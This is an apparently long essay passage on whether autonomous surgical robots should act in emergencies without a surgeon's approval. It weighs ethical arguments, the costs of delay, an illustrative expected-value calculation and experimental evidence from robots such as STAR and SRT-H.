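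The view that people are owed a human decision is more persuasive for weapons than for surgery. A person threatened by a weapon has good reason to want a human to consider his case, since the human might spare him. A bleeding patient has the opposite interest if a human decision would take too long, because a requirement meant to protect her would then endanger her. People can also usually give up what others owe them, so she might agree to the robot's emergency mode before the operation, within the limits of the rules on consent.

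A defender of human control could reply that some claims cannot be given up because they express respect for human beings in general. If control is such a claim and no benefit can outweigh it, an emergency exception is unjustified however many lives it would save. But the defender would have to explain why a human decision made beforehand is not enough. A surgeon who switches on the emergency mode after studying a particular patient's risk of bleeding has considered that patient's case, while a hospital that leaves the mode on for everyone has not. This view therefore gives a reason to prefer the surgeon's decision, even if the robot would act the same way under either.

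The three reasons also have different implications for the veto. As a safety measure, a veto is worth keeping if surgeons use it well more often than badly. As a means of accountability, it can mislead, because a surgeon with two seconds to object may seem responsible for an action she had no real chance to judge. And if the patient is owed a human decision, a veto does not provide one when the surgeon has no time to consider the action.

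### Whether an AI surgeon can serve beneficence

In *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?*, Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023) examine whether patients' fears about robot surgeons are reasonable. They conclude that an AI surgeon would be on a par with a human one, and arguably superior, although they leave to bioethics the question of how anyone could ensure that it pursues the patient's good. If they are right, their conclusion supports the claim that letting a robot act can be the more beneficent choice.

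In an emergency, a surgeon sometimes has to decide immediately, with no time to reflect or ask a colleague. Patuzzo and colleagues think she is then making a very fast rational calculation of the options, though people may credit her instinct. They add that good surgeons put their emotions aside while operating, and they infer that a machine without emotions could do the job best. They point out that human surgeons, too, sometimes have no answer to unexpected complications. If robots turned out to handle complications better, Patuzzo and colleagues would still allow a human surgeon to stand by for nervous patients, though they think this would meet an emotional need more than a rational one.

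The account of instinct is plausible, but it doesn't show that a machine could make the same calculation. An experienced surgeon may draw on what the anaesthetist has just said, how the tissue felt a minute ago and a similar case from years before. A robot that lacks this information may calculate faster and still choose worse. Patuzzo and colleagues also argue that an AI surgeon would be more predictable than a human because its reasoning is more efficient, but efficient reasoning can still go wrong if a sensor is faulty or the case is unlike anything in the training data. They present no trial of a robot in an emergency, and they acknowledge that surgery is far from having machines that need little or no supervision. Their claim that the robot would be superior is a conjecture about future machines, so it doesn't yet show the realistic prospect of success that overriding a duty requires.

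They also dismiss the standby surgeon too quickly. Even if robots did better on average, a surgeon might still recognise some cases in which the robot was failing. Whether she would help or get in the way needs to be tested, and a patient is not irrational to want her there.

A robot can serve beneficence without having any duty of its own, just as a good drug can, if the people who use it have good reason to expect that it will help. Patuzzo and colleagues go further and treat the AI surgeon as a colleague in the medical team. That comparison gives only weak support for suspending human control in an emergency. A surgeon lets the anaesthetist act without approving everything he does, partly because he is a trained professional who can explain his decisions and answer for them. A robot cannot answer for anything, so people who can are still needed even if it is called a colleague.

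### Precaution and the HOT-Bot framework

The argument so far allows exceptions that meet the right conditions. A stricter rule would keep a surgeon in control in every case, because people cannot be trusted to judge the exceptions well or because the technology is too uncertain. Jones and Bramstedt (2026) defend such a rule in *The Bot is Up!* Jones is a paediatric surgeon, and Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche. They rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act in advance to prevent harm.

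The HOT-Bot framework for developers is named after its three elements: humane, oversight and transparency. "Humane" covers beneficence along with safety, privacy, fairness and other values. Transparency means that surgeons and patients know what the robot's AI does and what its limits are. Oversight excludes the emergency exception because the surgeon must be able to control, override or stop the robot at all times. She also keeps ultimate accountability for the operation.

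Jones and Bramstedt support the framework with two fictional cases. In one, a robot without a surgeon in the loop misses a treatable cancer next to the surgical site, and doctors discover it only six months later. In the other, a robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and encourages other robots around the world to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients. Neither case involves an emergency too fast for a surgeon to handle. A surgeon watching the first robot would have had time to inspect the nearby tissue. The second case is a strong argument for a stop button and against letting surgical robots influence each other, but it does not show that a robot should wait for approval before sealing a burst vessel.

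Their proposal for uncertain robots is more relevant. A robot that detects something unexpected and cannot determine how to respond should alert the surgeon instead of guessing. An emergency mode could include this rule, so that the robot acted alone only when the signs of bleeding were clear and otherwise raised the alarm. The rule would not prevent every mistake, because a robot can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

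The best reply to the precautionary argument is that waiting is also dangerous. If a patient bleeds to death while the surgeon reads the robot's plan, and the robot could have sealed the vessel in time, the patient died because of the rule. Such deaths are easy to overlook because doctors will attribute them to the haemorrhage, whereas an artery torn by a robot will probably lead to an investigation. Jones and Bramstedt's own example of precaution allows for this kind of trade-off. Radiologists keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" rather than at zero, because patients need the scans.

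There is still some case for precaution when both choices are dangerous. Surgeons know from long experience what happens when they are slow, but nobody knows how an unsupervised robot would fail across thousands of emergencies. A fault in shared software could also injure patients in every hospital that uses it before anyone notices the pattern, whereas a slow surgeon harms one patient at a time. These are good reasons to introduce an emergency mode slowly and in few places, but weaker reasons to forbid one permanently. Jones and Bramstedt do not ask for a permanent ban, since they want the framework to hold back full autonomy "for now".

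Jones and Bramstedt's position is therefore closer to that of Ficuciello and colleagues than it first appears. Ficuciello and colleagues think comparisons of human and robot performance might one day justify suspending human control in an emergency, and Jones and Bramstedt oppose it until something changes. They do not specify what evidence would be enough. A strict rule also makes some of that evidence harder to obtain, because a robot that may never act alone builds up no record of doing so. Researchers could gather some of this evidence by having the robot compute a response during real emergencies without carrying it out, then comparing its choice with the surgeon's. That would test how well the robot recognizes emergencies and plans a response, but not how well it carries out the plan.

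### How far the exception might spread

Another argument for a strict rule is that people will stretch the word "emergency". A hospital might at first allow the exception only for severe bleeding from one kind of aneurysm, then for slower bleeding, and later for any complication that a busy surgeon might be slow to notice. It might also keep fewer surgeons on call because the robot can handle the first few minutes. The robot would then have to act alone more often, and the hospital's own staffing decisions would have created some of the emergencies used to justify the exception.

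Part of this worry is about the logic of the argument rather than about hospital managers. If beneficence favours the robot when it is faster than the surgeon, it might also favour the robot in routine surgery whenever it is more accurate. Patuzzo and colleagues come close to this general conclusion when they call the AI surgeon the more desirable choice.

The conditions for overriding a duty limit when a surgeon's control may be suspended. In routine surgery, the surgeon has time to read the robot's plan, so the patient can have both the robot's accuracy and the surgeon's control. Removing her approval would then fail the requirement that no better alternative be available. Removing it because of a staff shortage that the hospital could have avoided would fail the same requirement. This limit is less secure, however, if safety is the only reason for control. If studies found that supervising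 surgeons worsened a very good robot's performance by interfering, someone who cared only about safety would have no objection to removing them from routine operations too.

Even if the exception has a logical stopping place, people may not stop there. Software makes the limit easier to keep in one way, because fatigue can't lead a robot to treat an ordinary complication as an emergency. Someone has to change its criteria, and a hospital or regulator can require that person to justify the change. But the change may be as small as a slightly lower threshold for severe bleeding, and many small changes can add up to a large one. The objection supports a fixed list of approved emergencies and a check on every revision to it. Proponents of a complete ban would also have to show that such checks are likely to fail, or that the harm from their failure would exceed the harm from having no exception.

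### The duty not to harm

The remaining objection is that doctors should above all avoid doing harm. If the robot mistakes a shadow on the X-ray for bleeding and blocks a healthy artery, it injures someone who was in no danger. Many people think this is worse than when a surgeon is too slow to stop real bleeding and so fails to prevent a harm caused by the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes rules against harming as prohibitions that people must follow impartially and that can justify legal prohibitions, whereas rules of beneficence rarely justify punishing people who fail to help.

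Surgeons could not operate if non-maleficence forbade all harm, because every operation causes some injury. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, explains that for Beauchamp and Childress the principle rules out unnecessary or unjustified harm. This depends on whether the harm is proportionate to the expected good and whether another procedure could achieve the same good. A small risk of a false alarm may therefore be justified if the robot saves many patients and no safer method is fast enough. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it also matters less for a surgeon than for a passer-by, because the surgeon has taken responsibility for the patient. If she lets the patient bleed when a reliable remedy is available, she cannot excuse herself on the grounds that the disease caused the harm.

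Even if the robot saves more people than it injures, the patients it injures are not the ones it saves. A patient whose artery it blocks in a false alarm gains nothing from the rescue of somebody else. A defender of the exception can reply that before the operation nobody knows who will bleed and who will suffer a false alarm. If the emergency mode lowers a patient's overall risk of death, she has reason to want it switched on, even though it may injure her. This reply works only for patients who stand to gain from the mode. Someone with a very low risk of bleeding would be exposed to false alarms for almost no benefit, so the duty not to harm her is a good reason to leave it off.

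## What waiting for a human costs and what it prevents

An emergency mode lowers a patient's risk of death only if the time it saves reduces that risk more than acting on false alarms raises it. Doctors have measured the harm delay causes in several kinds of major bleeding, and engineers have worked out how to weigh such harm against the harm a machine does when it acts wrongly.

### What delay costs a bleeding patient

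Some of the best evidence concerns a drug rather than an operation: tranexamic acid, which slows the breakdown of blood clots. *Effect of treatment delay on the effectiveness and safety of antifibrinolytics* (Gayet-Ageron, Prieto-Merino and colleagues, 2017) combined two trials in which 40,138 people bleeding after an injury or childbirth received the drug or a placebo. Immediate treatment raised the odds of surviving the bleeding by about 70%. The benefit shrank by about a tenth with every 15 minutes of delay and was gone at three hours. Late treatment may also do harm. *Inhospital coagulation management and fluid replacement therapy*, a guideline on severe injuries, cites an analysis of one of these trials in which patients who got the drug after three hours were 44% more likely to bleed to death than those on the placebo.

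Patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, so those who got it at each delay had a fair comparison group. Studies of surgical delay lack such groups because researchers cannot ethically randomise how long a bleeding patient waits for an operation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Preoperative Imaging and Surgical Delay with Hemorrhagic Mortality*, reviewed 414 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at two South Korean trauma centres, 71 of whom bled to death. After adjustment for injury severity, each extra minute between arrival and incision was associated with 1.8% higher odds of bleeding to death, and the risk rose more steeply after about 90 minutes. For a patient with the group's average risk of 17.1%, two more minutes would correspond to a risk of about 17.6%.

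Without the adjustment, the patients who died had waited only slightly longer than the survivors, and the difference could have been due to chance. Park and colleagues also describe a study of more than 41,000 patients with penetrating abdominal wounds in which longer waits were associated with fewer deaths, probably because surgeons operate soonest on the worst injured, who are also the most likely to die. *Association of Time to Definitive Hemostasis With Mortality* (Wycoff, Hoag and colleagues, 2023) examines this bias and survival bias, both of which make delay look safer than it is. Survival bias arises because patients who die early cannot receive late treatment.

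Park and colleagues also studied a delay that provides information, as waiting for a surgeon's approval does. About a quarter of their patients had a CT scan first and reached surgery roughly 30 minutes later than the others. After the researchers balanced the two groups for severity, 14.3% of the scanned patients and 10.3% of the others bled to death, a difference that again could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the scans were harmless, and doctors scanned only patients who seemed stable enough to wait.

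A ruptured aortic aneurysm is almost always fatal without treatment. *Predictors of Mortality in Ruptured Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (Jehle, Ravanassa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Society for Vascular Surgery suggests intervening within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival. *Delay in Surgery for Ruptured Aortic Aneurysm in Hemodynamically Stable Patients* gives the time from arrival to surgery at two Japanese hospitals as 95.5 minutes for patients with low blood pressure and 152 minutes for the others. Spending two minutes reading a robot's plan would add little to these times.

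### When an aneurysm bursts during treatment

The case for the exception is stronger when a brain aneurysm bursts during treatment, because the instruments are already in the vessel. The usual treatment through the blood vessels is coil embolisation, in which a specialist packs the bulge with fine metal coils. Aoki, Murayama and colleagues (2024) report in *Risk factors and management of intraprocedural rupture during coil embolization* that patients do poorly after such a rupture. They studied guiding catheters that carry a balloon, which the specialist can use to block blood flow quickly. Having the balloon already in place reduces the need for a faster robot.

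The leak may also be only one of several urgent problems. Goto, Kutsuna and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, describe a 71-year-old woman who died after an aneurysm ruptured while doctors were placing coils alongside a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a vessel open. As the fourth coil went in, they felt sudden resistance, and the X-ray showed contrast dye leaking out of the vessel. Goto and colleagues explain that the team may then have to control the bleeding, reverse the drugs that prevent clotting, deal with a clot that blocks the vessel and drain fluid from the brain, all in quick succession. Reversing the drugs helps against the bleeding but makes a clot in the stent more likely. A robot limited to sealing the leak would leave these decisions to the team, and could make them harder if it sealed the vessel in a way that slowed the flow through the stent.

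The studies of trauma and aortic surgery measure delays before the patient reaches the operating room, so they cannot show how much harm a minute's delay does after a brain aneurysm bursts during surgery. That minute could reduce the benefit by much more than 0.7%. Anyone who wants to justify the exception for this case needs an estimate of that loss.

### Formal tests of when a machine should take over

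Engineers faced the same choice in aircraft, cars and industrial plants. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected value of each option, which is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The user has to estimate how often the person and the machine each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do. Neither the person nor the machine is the default choice, and the machine's mistakes are a reason to reject it only if they do more harm than the person's.

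Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied probability theory to a car whose driver fails to brake when the vehicle ahead slows sharply. The car's computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

P(warning works) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds)

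If the computer brakes, the last factor drops out:

P(braking works) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking)

The chance that a warning prevents an accident is the chance that automatic braking does, multiplied by one more probability, so it can't be higher. With invented values of 0.95 and 0.99 for braking and an additional 0.8 for the warning, braking prevents 94% of accidents and the warning prevents 75%.

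A computer that wrongly detects danger will intervene equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically. A needless warning annoys the driver, but needless braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could reduce such errors by waiting for more information. The delay would reduce the effectiveness of a warning more than that of automatic braking, because the driver would have less time to react.

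In the other example, a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Under "soft protection", the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can overpower it. Under "hard protection", the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, the driver cannot make a safe lane change.

Inagaki and colleagues had compared the policies in a driving simulator, using a computer that made no errors. Warnings did worse than automatic action because some drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection in the lane change, even though it was safer. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the machine take control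 automatically and letting the human take it back.

A robot that seals a vessel before the surgeon has reacted resembles the automatic brakes, while one that carries on after she has tried to stop it resembles hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan call machine-initiated control "indispensable" for avoiding accidents like those in their examples. This supports letting the robot act without the surgeon's approval when time is very short, but their remedy would still let her veto the action. Their simulator results do not show whether people would still welcome the machine's help after it had acted on a few false alarms.

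### An illustrative calculation

The same reasoning can be applied to an alarm from a surgical robot. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the alarm is true | 0.9 |
| s | Gain in the chance of survival if the robot acts at once on a true alarm | 0.6 |
| k | Share of that gain lost per minute | 0.05 |
| t | Delay for approval, in minutes | 2 |
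| a | Share of true cases in which the surgeon approves | 0.98 |
| c | Share of false alarms that the surgeon stops | 0.9 |
| h | Risk of death from a needless intervention | 0.2 |

If the robot acts at once on every alarm, the average gain is q·s and the average loss is (1 − q)·h. If it waits for approval, the gain shrinks to q·s·a·e^(−kt), because the surgeon refuses some true cases and the rest lose time. The loss also shrinks, to (1 − q)·(1 − c)·h, because she stops most false alarms. Removing approval therefore saves lives if

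q·s·(1 − a·e^(−kt)) > (1 − q)·c·h

The left side is what approval costs, and the right side is what it prevents.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Delay | Cost of approval | Deaths approval prevents | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 minutes | 0.061 | 0.018 | Remove approval |
| 0.9 | 6 seconds | 0.013 | 0.018 | Keep approval |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 0.034 | 0.090 | Keep approval |

In the first row, requiring approval causes 61 deaths per 1,000 alarms and prevents 18. Even if the surgeon never made a mistake, the two-minute delay would cause 51 deaths, and her review could prevent at most 20. With the row's original error rate and other values unchanged, approval would prevent more deaths than it causes if the delay were shorter than about 16 seconds, so it is worth keeping if she can decide in six. With a two-minute delay, approval would prevent more deaths than it causes only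 if fewer than about 73% of alarms were true.

The loss rate matters just as much. The assumed 5% a minute is about seven times the rate that Gayet-Ageron and colleagues found for tranexamic acid. At the drug's rate of 0.7% a minute and with a two-minute delay, requiring approval would cause almost exactly as much harm as it prevents, and more than half of the harm it causes would come from true cases that the surgeon wrongly refused.

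Aortic surgery offers a rough check on two other values. *Outcomes of aortic aneurysm surgery in England* covers 16,809 repairs of ruptured aneurysms between 2002 and 2015. Of these patients, 40.9% died in hospital. If nearly all of them would have died without surgery, the operation raised their chance of survival by a little under 0.6. Among emergency patients who had a repair on the day of admission without a recorded rupture, 20% died, which matches the assumed harm of a needless intervention. But these were major operations on ill people, many of whom needed them. A needless intervention in a brain vessel might kill less often and instead leave the patient disabled, which the calculation omits because it counts only deaths.

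It also treats the surgeon's control only as a safety measure, so someone who values that control for other reasons would require a wider margin before removing it.

### Removing the veto as well

Since a veto need not delay the robot, the case against it rests on the surgeon's mistakes. Let w be the share of true cases in which she wrongly stops the robot, and v the share of false alarms that she stops in time. Having no control at all is better only if

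q·s·w > (1 − q)·v·h

With the values in the table, the surgeon must be at least 27 times as likely to stop the robot on a false alarm as on a true one for her veto to save at least as many lives as it loses. The ratio is high because nine alarms in ten are assumed to be true, so a surgeon who stops the robot at random mostly stops it when it is right. If she wrongly vetoes 2% of true cases and catches 90% of false alarms, the veto loses 11 lives per 1,000 alarms and saves 18. If she has time to catch only half of the false alarms, it saves 10, and removing it becomes slightly better. When only half of the alarms are true, the required ratio falls to 3, and the surgeon should keep her veto in both cases.

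Two of the formula's assumptions favour opposite sides. Assuming that a timely veto prevents all the harm favours the veto, since a robot stopped halfway through a repair may already have done some. Assuming that a patient gains nothing when the surgeon wrongly stops treatment favours letting the robot proceed without her, since she may be able to treat the bleeding by hand. If she achieves half of the robot's benefit that way, the number of lives lost to wrongful vetoes is halved. Even the hurried surgeon who catches only half of the false alarms should then keep the veto, because it would save 10 lives per 1,000 alarms and lose 5.

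The team can also treat the patient by hand while the surgeon reads the plan. If they can stop the bleeding with a balloon, each minute of waiting causes almost no additional deaths. Requiring approval then leads to about 11 deaths per 1,000 alarms, all from wrongful refusals, and prevents 18. The surgeon can take as long as the brain tolerates the blocked vessel. The argument for acting without her approval is therefore strongest where nobody has a quick temporary remedy.

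### How well people supervise machines

The surgeon's error rates in the calculation are also guesses, and research on automation gives reasons to be careful with them. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish three parts of situation awareness: noticing the important facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. A surgeon may miss a small leak on the screen, mistake it for an artefact, or recognise it but misjudge how fast it will grow. Even if she gets all three right, she may run out of time to act.

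Surgeons with automation bias trust the machine too readily and will let false alarms through, but surgeons can also trust it too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* points to a tendency to disregard an imperfect aid's advice even when it might help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes one cause, the "cry-wolf effect", in which operators who have heard too many false alarms begin to ignore the machine's advice altogether. A surgeon in that state would refuse or veto true alarms.

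In this calculation, a surgeon who trusts the robot too much does less harm than one might expect, because she stops fewer false alarms but also refuses fewer true cases. If she approves every true alarm within six seconds, the delay loses about 3 lives per 1,000 alarms, so requiring her approval is worthwhile if she catches at least one false alarm in seven. If she takes two minutes, it is not worthwhile, because patients wait for a decision that was nearly always going to be yes. Distrust does more harm when most alarms are true. Wrongly vetoing one true case in ten would lose 54 lives per 1,000 alarms, while stopping every false alarm would save 20.

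People also find it harder to take over from a machine the more it has been doing. Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments on this question in 2014 and found that with more automation, people had less work and performed better while the system functioned, but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the usual way of automating an industrial process, which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, can expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. A surgeon supervising an emergency robot has much the same responsibility.

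The emergency mode could come to seem more necessary as surgeons lose skill. If robots take over most vessel repairs, surgeons will get less practice, and treatment by hand will become a worse alternative to the robot. Each wrongful veto will then do more harm, which will strengthen the case for removing the veto from surgeons whose skill automation has reduced. Surgeons would still need that skill without a veto, because somebody must take over if the robot fails halfway.

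Most of these findings come from driving, aviation, industry and laboratory tasks, and surgeons may do better or worse. A hospital could find out by showing surgeons recorded ruptures and false alarms in a simulator, at realistic speed, and counting how often they decided correctly. False alarms would need to be as rare as in practice, because people behave differently when they expect one in every session.

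### Who declares the emergency

If the robot identifies the emergency itself, as Ficuciello and colleagues imagine, the chance that an alarm is true depends on how common the emergency is. Ruptures during treatment are rare. Ismail, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Intraprocedural re-rupture during endovascular treatment of ruptured intracranial aneurysms*, counted 17 in 702 treatments of aneurysms that had already bled, or 2.4%. Suzuki, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical and Hemodynamic Features of Aneurysm Rupture in Coil Embolization*, found ruptures in six of 435 aneurysms, only some of which had bled before.

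A hypothetical detector recognises 95% of ruptures and raises a false alarm in 5% of uneventful treatments. In 1,000 treatments with Ismail and colleagues' rate of rupture, it would give about 23 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be true. At that level, the calculation clearly favours keeping the surgeon's approval, even with a two-minute delay. For nine in ten of its alarms to be true, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm in nearly 400 uneventful treatments. If ruptures were as rare as in Suzuki and colleagues' series, it could raise no more than one in almost twice as many.

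Engineers can make a detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real ruptures. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to misses, which makes sense when an alarm only alerts a person. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of alarms that a person then checks, shows that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and the person together. A hospital should therefore not let a robot act on alarms from a detector designed to alert surgeons. It could instead use two thresholds, a low one for alerting the surgeon to a possible leak and a much higher one for letting the robot act without her.

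If the detector's alarm also suspends human control, a false alarm that makes the robot treat a healthy vessel also removes the surgeon who could have caught the error. A sensor error alone can then harm the patient, whereas under ordinary supervision the surgeon would also have to miss it, and those two failures are largely independent.

One solution is to have a person declare the emergency and let the robot choose the treatment. A surgeon may need two minutes to judge an unfamiliar plan but only a few seconds to confirm that the patient is bleeding, which is a short enough delay to justify asking her. Her answer is most useful if it draws on evidence the robot lacks. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the person and the machine as observers whose information partly overlaps, and the more it overlaps, the more often the same sign will mislead both. If the surgeon looks only at the X-ray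 image that triggered the alarm, she may repeat the robot's mistake. The patient's blood pressure, a remark from the anaesthetist or unexpected resistance in the catheter gives her a separate reason to agree or disagree.

The surgeon might also fail to answer because she is busy or has not noticed the question. The robot could then start by itself after a fixed wait, if the signs of bleeding passed the higher threshold and she could still stop it. This is close to the veto arrangement that Ficuciello and colleagues considered, except that the surgeon judges only whether there is an emergency. With the invented values above, the wait should last seconds rather than minutes. A hospital would have to set it from its own figures for false alarms, the speed of its surgeons and the harm done by each minute of bleeding.

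## What autonomous surgical robots have been shown to do

Even if the wait is short, an emergency mode helps the patient only if the robot then treats her about as quickly and as well as the surgeon would. Most of the evidence on whether robots can do this comes from animals and from organs outside the body. Robots perform some tasks on patients by themselves, but those tasks are planned and a surgeon supervises them.

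### Autonomous functions already used on patients

*At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes what the few surgical robots above level 1 autonomy do alone. At level 2, the CorPath GRX, which works inside blood vessels, makes limited movements by itself to help with navigation. At level 3, the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue within an outline, angle and depth that the surgeon has set. It can't work outside those limits, and a surgeon always watches it. Most of these robots treat hard tissue such as bone, and their tasks are simpler than keyhole surgery on soft organs.

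Lee and colleagues' count of robots cleared up to 2023, which found none above level 3, still seems to be the standard one. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, gives the same shares for levels 1 and 3, so its figures probably don't cover robots cleared after 2023.

*Surgery 4.0*, which rates robots more generously, also places laser eye surgery at level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Patients accept a machine that cuts by itself under these conditions. But the eye is held still and the plan is ready before the laser fires, and neither is possible when an artery bursts.

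### STAR's bowel surgery in pigs

In 2016 the autonomous stitching robot STAR joined cut pig intestine in open surgery, a task that involves handling soft tissue that moves. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR outperformed human surgeons on a range of tasks, though in a carefully controlled setting. The bowel lay outside the body, where the team could hold it steady, and a human supervised each step.

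*Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of a keyhole version of the STAR robot on four live pigs. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2022. A surgeon first cut the bowel, suspended the two ends with threads and placed fluorescent markers on the corners. STAR proposed stitching plans for an operator to choose from, and timed its movements to the pauses between breaths. After each stitch it imaged the bowel again, and if the tissue had shifted by more than 3 mm, it prompted the operator to start a new plan.

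A week later, the bowel had healed about as well as in a pig that a surgeon had stitched by hand. But STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26. Supervision accounted for about ten of STAR's minutes, so even without it the robot would have needed twice as long as the surgeon. Removing supervision would also have removed the operator's corrections, which 29 of STAR's 86 stitches required. The surgeon repositioned her needle too, on nine of 21 stitches, but she noticed and corrected her mistakes herself, while STAR needed the operator to do so.

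Saeidi and colleagues had earlier compared the methods on synthetic bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons did and placed 83% of them correctly at the first attempt. In the living pigs, which were not emergency cases, that figure fell to 66%. Swollen tissue no longer fitted the tool's jaw, gas leaked from the abdomen and the instrument bent under load.

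### Robots that learn from recorded operations

STAR follows rules that engineers wrote. Newer robots use imitation learning, in which software learns to connect camera images with arm movements by copying recordings of people doing the task. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot this way for one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the tubes attached to the organ. One program converts the camera image into an instruction in ordinary words, such as to move the right arm to the right, and a second program converts the instruction into movement. The robot completed the phase without human correction on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and not used in its training.

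*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the phase had 17 steps and that the training recordings covered 34 organs and lasted about 17 hours. The robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was nearly 41% slower. For this comparison, the researchers altered the instruments so they didn't clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue.

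Eight successes also don't rule out a fairly unreliable robot. A robot that failed in a quarter of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in ten.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested imitation learning in live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix in four rabbits, nearly all rehearsals without electric current. A two-armed robot trained on the recordings then operated on four other rabbits. In three, it gripped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electrified instrument, without the surgeon touching the controls of the arms. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it reached any tissue, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

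The surgeon had to tell the robot by keypress which of four phases the operation had reached. A program was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Similar programs usually do much better, and Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery*, give accuracies of 85–95% for systems that identify the steps of an operation. Yee and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the change of endoscope between training and use. If a new camera can reduce accuracy this much in a planned operation, an emergency detector would need testing on every camera it might be used with.

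None of these experiments shows a robot working faster than a surgeon. The rabbit robot took 15 to 34 seconds, while the surgeon's recorded attempts averaged less than ten, though these were rehearsals without current, which are quicker than real cuts. Both STAR and the rabbit robot had deliberate speed limits, so later versions may come closer to the surgeon's speed.

A robot's advantage may instead be that it decides faster. The rabbit robot's software typically computed its next movements in 24 milliseconds. A robot that is 41% slower than a surgeon would take about 85 seconds over a repair she completes in one minute, so it would finish first only if it started at least 25 seconds before her. Such a head start is plausible when she has to work out what is wrong, but much less so when she recognises the leak at once and already has an instrument in place.

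### Bleeding control

In *Autonomous Robotic Suction to Clear the Surgical Field for Hemostasis*, Richter, Shen and colleagues (2020) divide the control of a burst small or medium vessel into four stages: clearing away the blood, finding its source, gripping the vessel and closing it. They automated the first. Their software treats movement in the camera image as flowing blood and guides a suction tool upstream, towards the place where blood first appeared. They tested the detection on a real haemorrhage during thyroid surgery, but they tested the robot's suction only on red fluid in an artificial cavity.

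*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the emergency that Ficuciello and colleagues had in mind. Fan's team pumped warm artificial blood through a pig's spleen outside the body and cut it with a scalpel. One robotic arm cleared the blood while another moved an electrified hook over the wound to seal it by heat. In seven cuts, each 5 to 10 mm long, the hook treated 82.9% of the bleeding surface on average. It covered at least 97% in four cuts but only about half in one of the two deeper ones, where it got stuck.

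Fan and colleagues did not measure whether covering the wound stopped the bleeding. Their image software was too slow for a full test with continuously flowing blood. The software found bleeding in 98% of the test images that contained it, but about two fifths of the area it marked lay outside the blood that people had outlined. A supervisor confirmed the wound before the robot moved, so the trials don't show how often the robot would have acted on a false alarm.

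Larger vessels may need stitches. *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (2024) describes a robot called µSTAR that sutured five pig arteries, each about 5 mm wide and outside the body. Three surgeons did the same for comparison. The robotic arm lost its connection five times, and the team had to reconnect it each time. If the robot stopped during an operation with an artery half closed, the patient would need a surgeon immediately.

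### Catheters, trauma care and humanoid robots

None of the robots in these experiments worked inside blood vessels, where the repair in the original example takes place. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists autonomous navigation in blood vessels as an area of research, along with work on mechanical thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes a clot through a catheter. The thrombectomy work includes world models, which predict how a scene will change after each movement. Successful navigation would support only part of the argument, because the emergency repair also requires the robot to seal the leak without tearing the vessel further or blocking a healthy branch.

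Battlefield deaths show the need for faster trauma care. Fan and colleagues cite an analysis of American battlefield deaths between 2001 and 2011 in which 87% of those who died of injuries did so before reaching a treatment facility. Of the deaths in that group that doctors might have prevented, 91% involved bleeding. The deadliest kind is severe bleeding inside the torso, where nobody can press on the wound from outside. A robot that can seal shallow cuts in a spleen is still far from able to treat such bleeding.

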